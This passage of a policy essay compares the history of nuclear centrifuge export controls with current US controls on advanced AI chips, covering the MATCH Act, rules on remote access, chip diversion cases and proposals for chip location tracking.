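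Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. According to Nextgov, he thinks they still help limit the spread of more powerful centrifuges and of other ways to make bomb material. As Jenkins summarises the argument, controls also make a state's task harder by forcing it to develop the technology itself and spend time on the problems that follow. ACDA had hoped for this effect in Pakistan. Kemp therefore disagrees with defenders of the controls mostly about how much time a state loses by developing the technology itself, and whether it would have done so anyway.

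In 2017 Kemp extended the argument to nine countries that became able to make nuclear weapons but, as far as anyone knows, did not immediately try to build them. He has also acknowledged that development time ought to depend on both a country's industry and the effort it made, but that he cannot separate their effects statistically because there are too few programmes and the staff and budgets of most are unknown.

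### From a prototype to a plant

Whether Iraq's programme succeeded depends on how success is defined. With German help, Iraq ran a centrifuge with uranium just under three years after starting serious work, which is within Kemp's usual range. But it never completed a cascade or made a suitable rotor of its own. Kemp includes both Iraq and Libya among his 20 countries, though he notes that Libya's programme never succeeded.

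A plant also needs thousands of machines that perform alike and run for years, and its timetable depends heavily on the output of each one. Kemp's 5,000 machines must each produce about 1 SWU a year, close to what Degussa's centrifuge could do. Zippe's Virginia machine produced about 0.43 SWU a year. At that rate, a plant would need more than 11,600 centrifuges to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year, and Kemp's assembly line would take over two years to build them. Levin and colleagues included Zippe's original machine only for comparison, because they did not think it feasible even for their smaller plant.

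Another problem with Kemp's cases is that all nine programmes that followed the publication of Zippe's reports had begun by 1979, but the Zangger Committee did not list centrifuge components in detail until 1984. These countries had no foreign help with the design, but they could buy strong metals, machine tools and electrical equipment on the open market. Their experience shows that a small team can develop a centrifuge in an ordinary industrial economy, but it is weaker evidence that a state can do so when suppliers refuse its orders.

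Kemp can reply that the early teams used basic workshop equipment, so the later lists would have made little difference to them. He points out that the technology has not advanced while most countries' industries have improved. Modern machine tools and desktop computers should make the same design easier to build now than in 1960. North Korea's expansion since 2010, with few visible imports, is consistent with this, although North Korea began with sample machines from Pakistan and bought materials in bulk.

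Other specialists think manufacturing remains a serious obstacle. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* describes Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as unable to make centrifuges themselves and reliant on illicit or questionable foreign purchases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* says that building a centrifuge has become easier but is still not easy, and that the necessary materials, parts and precision tools are unusual enough for governments to monitor the trade in them.

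Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya may have bought abroad because they had to, or because Khan and various European firms offered them a shortcut, which then tied them to an unnecessarily difficult design. Kemp prefers the second explanation and notes that all four states had started work before their illicit suppliers became involved. But starting is easy, and their early efforts produced little. Iraq's engineers, for instance, could not make parts precisely enough for their first machine. That machine was a Beams design rather than the simpler Soviet type, however, so their failure does not fully test Kemp's claim.

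### Badly run programmes

Even Kemp thinks a state must still meet the difficult requirement of knowing how to run a research programme. He told MIT News that Libya's political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions held it back, and that Iraq's possibly did too. In such countries, he said, barriers to technology can make these weaknesses worse.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans found that successful weapons projects started before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those started later took about 17. He attributes the slowdown mainly to how the projects were managed. He argues that scientists work best when political leaders respect their professional independence, and that leaders in states with weak institutions tend to interfere, set impossible deadlines and reward loyalty over competence.

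A defender of export controls would also expect that slowdown, since the NPT and the suppliers' lists date from the same period. We cannot tell from the averages alone which explanation is right, but the two causes probably reinforced each other. A well-run laboratory can respond to a refused order by assigning a few good engineers to develop a substitute, while a badly run one may have nobody to spare, or may hide the problem from its leaders until it delays everything else.

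The five best-known programmes aimed at weapons show how hard it is to isolate the effect of controls.

| State | Start of centrifuge work | First working cascade | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | By 1975 | Date uncertain, substantial capacity by about 1983 | Difficult design and blocked imports |
| Iraq | 1987 | None | Could not make rotors before the 1991 war |
| Libya | 1980s | None known to have enriched uranium | Poor organisation, then incomplete deliveries |
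| Iran | About 1985 to 1987 | Ten machines in 2003, a full cascade in 2006 | Poor design and parts, then a suspension during talks |
| North Korea | Late 1980s | Unknown, probably before November 2010 | Learning to make machines and run them together |

The causes in the last column are judgements, and another analyst might reasonably choose others. Iran's delay is particularly hard to divide between causes. Khan's customers received unreliable help and the same troublesome design as Pakistan, so Iran would have had difficulties even without export controls. But Iran was buying from Khan partly because it could not order a centrifuge plant from a reputable company. Some of the delay should therefore be attributed to the controls, even though no official ever blocked a particular shipment of good centrifuges.

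Counting refused licences understates what the controls achieved, because they also deterred sales that nobody proposed, knowing they would be refused. Urenco could have built Iran or Libya a modern plant far faster than Khan could, but neither state had a realistic prospect of buying one. The most defensible estimate is that controls delayed a determined state by several years when it depended on imports, and perhaps by very little when it did not. Only the two-year figure for Pakistan comes from an official assessment, and no one seems to have made a comparable one for the other four programmes.

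### What governments did with the time

In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argues that export controls are more valuable than they may seem, given how much diplomatic effort it takes to gain a delay of a few years. The controls rarely stop a determined state directly, but by slowing and frustrating its programme they give its leaders more time to change their minds, or other governments more time to act.

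Iraq clearly shows the value of delay, though its own manufacturing failures caused most of the delay. If its engineers had mastered steel rotors in 1988, Iraq might have had a working cascade when it invaded Kuwait. After years of poor results, Muammar Qaddafi had little to lose by giving up Libya's programme in 2003, and the end of sanctions was worth much more to him.

Pakistan made better use of the delay than its opponents did. According to the Wilson Center, a Belgian diplomat who received the American demarche in 1978 doubted that Pakistan would give up the programme voluntarily. The United States cut off most aid in April 1979, but after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December it wanted Pakistan's help, and in 1981 it agreed to a large new aid package. The demarches had gained the United States two years, but by then it had little intention of forcing Pakistan to stop. The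 National Security Archive calls the effort to slow Pakistan's programme half-hearted because of these Cold War priorities.

Sanctions may do more before a programme starts than after. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions deters states that depend heavily on the United States, while the states that go ahead are mostly those with less to lose. This would explain why sanctions look ineffective against known programmes. The same selection affects estimates of delay. If expensive and uncertain procurement helps to deter a hesitant government, that government never appears in the table, and analysts measure the effect of controls only on the most determined buyers.

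Kemp reaches a similar view of diplomatic pressure, which he notes succeeded with Taiwan and South Korea, because they relied on the United States for their security, but failed with Pakistan and Iran. He concludes that governments should do more to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of a stronger neighbour. Koch's argument suggests that both this effort and export controls are needed, because security guarantees and negotiations take years to arrange and controls can delay a programme in the meantime.

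Jenkins applied Kemp's argument to the Iran talks in 2014. He asked whether Western governments should really abandon an agreement because Iran wanted to keep a few thousand more centrifuges, if restrictions on technology were only a hurdle. The 2015 deal cut the number of centrifuges and required inspectors to count rotors and bellows. Together, these measures gave other governments time to respond that export controls alone could not, because a sudden expansion would have been visible early enough.

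Other governments can use a delay only if they know about the programme. According to Kemp, the United States did not learn that the Soviet Union had large centrifuge plants until about 34 years after the first one opened, and then only because Russia disclosed them. Khan's customers were easier to find because intelligence agencies were watching his network.

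## What the record suggests about controlling AI hardware inputs

Some writers on AI policy want governments to control advanced computer chips much as they control the means of making nuclear weapons. Training, the process that creates an AI model, can require thousands of specialised chips running for months. Governments can withhold these chips because they are physical objects that few companies can make, unlike data and software, which are easy to copy. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026 it extended the restrictions to overseas data centres that rent out computing power to Chinese companies.

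### Comparing chips with centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes an early version of the comparison, likening an AI chip to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and data to uranium. It also suggests that chips may be easier to control. Citing earlier research, it reports that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making an AI chip are carried out by a single company.

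Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium by licensing sales, tracking where each chip goes and controlling the components used to make them. Their main worry here is terrorists and small hostile states, so they think China might cooperate by guarding its own chips, just as the United States benefits when Russia guards its uranium.

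In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a treaty modelled on the NPT. Its members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that meet the safety standards of a new international agency. The treaty would build on existing American and allied controls, which also cover silicon wafers, chip design software, lithography machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and advanced optics. American rules have a separate entry for high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.

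Centrifuge parts are a closer precedent for chips than uranium is. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with uranium is limited because chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they can nuclear material, and because an advanced model has many more uses than highly enriched uranium. New rotors and bellows are not radioactive either, so suppliers have always had to control them through licences, records and tips from manufacturers.

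### Data centres that satellites can see

The largest data centres are more like Oak Ridge than a centrifuge plant. Belfield expects that by 2030 a single training run could need 5 gigawatts, 25,000 times the 200 kW that Habib allows for a small centrifuge plant. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. While that remains true, governments do not need to track chip purchases to discover that a country has a very large data centre, though they may still want to deny it chips.

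The experience with centrifuges would become much more relevant if developers could spread the same computing over many sites. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) at sites on different continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the sites needed to synchronise only once every 38 minutes. These models are small, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to the largest ones. If it could, a developer might divide 5 gigawatts among 1,000 sites of 5 megawatts each, none of which would stand out.

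A fall in the power needed would have a similar effect. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, which is a steady 150 kW and less than Habib's centrifuge plant. BLOOM is far behind current models, but the computation needed to reach any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Ball (2025) estimates in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that algorithms improve by about 400 per cent a year, or fivefold. If electricity use fell at the same rate, a task that now takes 5 gigawatts would take 200 kW in a little over six years. The most advanced developers would presumably have moved on to larger tasks by then, so their data centres might be as visible as ever.

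New hardware could also make the present controls less useful. A government that had controlled exports of only the porous barriers used in gaseous diffusion would have missed the centrifuge. Today's chip controls are likewise defined by the performance of familiar kinds of processor, and a very different design might need other materials and suppliers. This change is more speculative than the other two, which are already happening as developers spread out their training and use less power for a given result.

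Observers who can see a data centre still learn little about the work inside it. Ansari notes that they cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computing by power use alone, and that no published study has measured how often a test based on power use would raise a false alarm. Satellite images also cannot show who is renting the chips.

### Fewer suppliers further down

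American controls on AI hardware covered chipmaking equipment early, whereas centrifuge controls expanded step by step from products to parts and tools. Lawmakers are now trying to extend the AI hardware controls further into the supply chain. The MATCH Act, which American senators introduced in April 2026, would press allied countries to adopt American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China.

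The bill's most important target is ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV lithography machines. Two of its key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Restrictions on ASML's sales therefore affect companies in a third country, and Zeiss has warned that the American measures could disrupt global supply chains.

Each step down the centrifuge supply chain usually led to goods with more manufacturers and more innocent customers, whereas in chipmaking the number of suppliers at first shrinks. Many companies design chips, but Ansari counts only three that made the most advanced processors as of 2023: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. All three depend on ASML for EUV machines, and ASML depends on a few makers of specialised parts. Controlling the parts could therefore be easier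 than controlling the chips.

This advantage probably does not extend to the pumps, valves and sensors inside a lithography machine. Many other industries use these parts, so controls on them would run into the same trouble as controls on the vacuum equipment Iran bought. Machines already delivered are another problem, as they were in Iraq, because a chip factory can keep using them. But lithography machines need expert maintenance and spare parts, so their supplier keeps some influence after the sale.

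### Allies who object to the MATCH Act

A buyer needs only one willing supplier, as Pakistan showed when it turned from Germany to China for its ring magnets. The MATCH Act is meant to prevent such switching for chipmaking equipment, but it depends on the cooperation of governments that dislike being told what to do.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). A week earlier, his foreign minister had said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Chinese state media have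 an interest in publicising this quarrel, but they quote named officials, and Xinhua was relaying a report by Politico.

Sefcovic said that Europe's controls were already effective and offered closer coordination with the United States, so the dispute is mainly about who decides. Britain avoided such a dispute in 1978 by asking other governments to copy its ban on frequency converters. An American law that reaches foreign companies might bring in reluctant suppliers faster than requests would. But it could also lose the United States some goodwill, which matters because enforcement depends on foreign customs officers and police who are willing to help.

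As with centrifuge components, concentrated supply has both an advantage and a risk for controls on AI hardware. Belfield's treaty would need only five producers to take part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. That makes agreement easier to reach than among the 48 governments of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But if only one country makes a machine, that country can end the control by refusing to cooperate.

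The nuclear suppliers could also appeal to the NPT, which almost every state has joined. No comparable treaty covers AI, and the American controls are aimed largely at China, a huge market for chips and chipmaking machines. If China began exporting advanced chips, it would become a major supplier outside the agreement and would have little reason to follow rules that other countries had written against it.

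The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that American lawmakers moved in July to add it and two other measures to the annual defence bill. One of the others would let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China, and the third, the Chip Security Act, deals with tracking chips. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed stronger restrictions for the first time.

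### Chips just below the limit

After the first controls of 2022, Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sold China chips that stayed just below the limits, much as makers of frequency converters had done with the 600 Hz limit. These chips, the A800 and H800, were versions of its best chips with slower connections to other chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek said that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The United States tightened the limits in 2023 to cover both chips. Nvidia then designed the less powerful H20 for China, and in April 2025 the United States required a licence for that too.

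Nvidia broke no rule by designing these chips. With a numerical limit, manufacturers know exactly what they may sell, which helps honest exporters but also makes the limit easier to design around. DeepSeek's use of the H800 shows that a chip below the limit can still be good enough for the use the government wanted to prevent, just as weak ring magnets could have suited Iran's IR-1.

The newest American limit, a rule on rented computing from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that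 provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, which measures how fast chips calculate, adjusted for the length of the numbers they handle. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At up to 700 watts each, these chips would draw up to about 530 kW. That is more than twice the power of Habib's centrifuge plant but very little for a data centre. Nobody could pick out such a cluster from above, so officials will have to rely on what operators and suppliers tell them.

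The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres that share their work, to stop providers from staying below the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to keep the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest, so companies are already considering how to arrange their business around the limit. A later change of use can also require a licence. Suppliers cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign product, a stricter standard than the test for a frequency converter inside a machine tool.

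BIS takes a different approach to chips that may be designed to fall below a limit. For many advanced processors, factories must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless evidence shows otherwise. The November rule gives factories fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is not on an approved list. Uncertainty now counts against the buyer, and makers of harmless chips have more to prove. In 1978, by contrast, British officials had to show that a converter belonged in an enrichment plant.

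### Chinese factories and the effect of denial

*US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026) presents the claim that restrictions only make China stronger. It appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with good reason to discourage new controls. The argument is still reasonable, because Chinese data centres that cannot buy the best foreign chips have to buy more from Chinese firms, which gives those firms money and experience.

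Outside estimates of China's progress vary widely. Ansari cites one researcher who describes Chinese chipmaking as generations behind in important areas such as EUV lithography, and another who finds Chinese chips approaching recent Western designs. Both may be right, because a company can design a good chip without being able to manufacture it cheaply or in large numbers. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments put Chinese self-sufficiency years or decades away.

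As with North Korea's centrifuges, it is hard to tell how much of this progress the controls caused. China was investing heavily in chips before 2022 and would have had commercial reasons to continue without the controls. In a theoretical model that Ansari describes, very strict controls can speed up a rival's own development, while loose ones encourage evasion. The model may well be right about the direction of both effects, but it cannot show how close current American policy is to either extreme.

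Whether domestic production defeats the controls depends on their aim. If the aim is to keep China's AI industry behind America's, Chinese factories have to catch up with an industry that keeps improving, and the controls succeed to some degree in every year that they lag. If the aim is to prevent anyone from training a model that could help make a biological weapon, the capability needed stays fixed. A country with inferior chips can use more of them and wait for better algorithms, much as Iran installed thousands of weak centrifuges. The controls would then delay such a model, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments may need to use the delay to prepare for the spread of the technology.

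### What sales records showed about Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a company based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. American authorities have been investigating whether it diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. The data centres were not secret, but investigators needed to know how many chips Megaspeed had bought and whether all of them were where they should have been.

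According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, cited in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed that it looked into possible false declarations about servers sent through its territory to Malaysia.

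Purchase records suit this kind of case best. A government that knows how many chips a company received can count those in its data centres and ask about any difference, as inspectors once could with Iran's rotors. The records are more complete than any that existed for centrifuges, because Nvidia sells so many of the chips itself. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of advanced chips.

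Relying on sellers to report suspicious customers has drawbacks, because not every company would do what Emerson did in 1978 when it reported its Pakistani customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed. The case shows why a government might prefer a register it can check against other evidence, such as customs data, though it does not show that Nvidia withheld anything from investigators. Ansari describes research that uses trade statistics to identify countries that restricted chips may be passing through.

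Governments also have to act on what they learn. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China. American officials faced a similar conflict between enforcing controls and preserving relations with Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

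Other cases are much larger than anything in the centrifuge trade. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with illegally moving servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. That is more than 35,000 times the value of the ring magnets China sold Pakistan. Such cases show that smuggling is a serious business, but not how much of it succeeds. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, calls the diversion of chips to China indisputable but says that its exact volume is unknown.

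The November rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. It exempts many sales to companies with American headquarters, but exporters must report them. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must also identify their users. Those already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

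Renting out chips lets the provider keep them in its own building, monitor how heavily a customer uses them, and cut off access. Similarly, a reactor owner who buys enrichment from Urenco receives the fuel but not the centrifuges. A complete ban on renting would eliminate this source of information and might make Chinese companies more willing to buy smuggled chips.

### Chips that report where they are

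A centrifuge rotor cannot tell anyone where it is, but a chip might be able to. The best-developed proposal uses the speed of light. A server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the reply takes $t$ seconds, the chip's distance $d$ from the server cannot be more than

$$d_{\max} = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 km away. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. (Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip moved from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but over that distance it would be tens of milliseconds.)

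The test can show that a chip is close enough to the server, but a slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved, because the network may be busy or the signal may have taken a long route. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not always Malaysia from Singapore. If someone extracted the chip's secret code, another device could answer in its place.

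CSET concludes that such checks would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but that they also have significant shortcomings that policymakers have paid too little attention to. It recommends combining them with physical inspections and having a certified independent body run the servers. It expects the cost to be manageable but not trivial. Ansari cites a much lower estimate of under $1 million over several years, but this seems to cover a network of a few dozen servers rather than all the work of following up on missing chips.

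The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

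The Chip Security Act may not lead to location checks at all. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits of the buyer's site. Rehman objects that a buyer who knows when auditors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

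More ambitious proposals would let someone control a chip after its sale. Some would make the chip count its own calculations or work only with a fixed group of other chips. In one scheme, a chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expired, somewhat like a frequency converter limited by software to less than 600 Hz. Ansari finds that the functions most useful for verifying a treaty are also the least developed. Leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and it might take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

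Buyers have good reason to distrust such functions. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible hidden controls in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Hendrycks and colleagues unintentionally strengthen the suspicion. They propose that chips should verify their location and disable themselves if moved to an unauthorised place, but they also describe how states could sabotage a rival's AI projects, including with cyberattacks that make its chips fail more often. They note that training results are hard to predict even without faults, which would help to conceal an attack. The high failure rate of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges helped to conceal sabotage in the same way.

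A buyer who has read both proposals may doubt that a function installed for tracking will be used only for tracking. The same fear gave Iran another reason to make parts at home. A hidden function would damage trust most if the buyer found it, but even an openly declared one could persuade a country to prefer its own inferior chips.

Limiting what the function can do would help. A chip that only responds to a timed signal gives a foreign government much less power than one the government can switch off. Ansari points out that the IAEA cannot disable a nuclear plant remotely, and thinks many states would reject such power over their data centres. Some designers have suggested requiring several governments to agree before anyone could stop a chip. Ansari also argues that these functions need not be impossible to defeat, as long as tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find. The IAEA's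 seals and cameras already work this way.

### Large markets, short generations and copied models

AI chips have far more legitimate buyers than rotors or bellows. An order for 10,000 bellows was suspicious in itself, but a company may want 10,000 AI chips to run a customer-service program or search for new drugs. In this respect the chips are more like maraging steel, which is worth withholding even though an order for it reveals little about the buyer.

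The controls can still leave most of the chip industry alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip, so governments would not have to license every telephone and car. The controls would still affect ordinary businesses that need the advanced chips and are in restricted countries.

Short hardware generations help the controls because an AI company that stops buying new chips soon falls behind its competitors, whereas Iran still enriches uranium with the IR-1, a centrifuge based on a 1970s design. Belfield argues that this makes advanced chips hard to stockpile, unlike the maraging steel that Iraq kept for years. But rapid change also forces officials to keep revising their limits, and it brings large numbers of old chips up for resale. These chips are still as fast as when they were new, and better algorithms can make their calculations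 more useful.

The hardest problem is that a trained AI model, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied. Training produces a file of numbers called model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model with far less computing power than the training took. Sastry and colleagues therefore regard the release of weights as a serious threat to any system that relies on controlling chips. They contrast it with nuclear weapon designs, which are often of little use to a state that lacks the material and skills to build a bomb. Centrifuge designs are a less reassuring example, because Gernot Zippe's published reports did help other countries start programmes. Those countries still had to build thousands of machines, however, whereas someone who downloads a model receives the finished product.

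In January 2025 the United States added certain model weights to its export control list. The government announced that May that it would not enforce the wider rule that contained this entry, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the entry. American controls now concentrate on hardware, which still limits how many copies of a model someone can run at once and how fast each one works. Those limits matter a great deal to a country that wants AI to do the work of millions of people, but much less if a single copy is enough to do serious harm.
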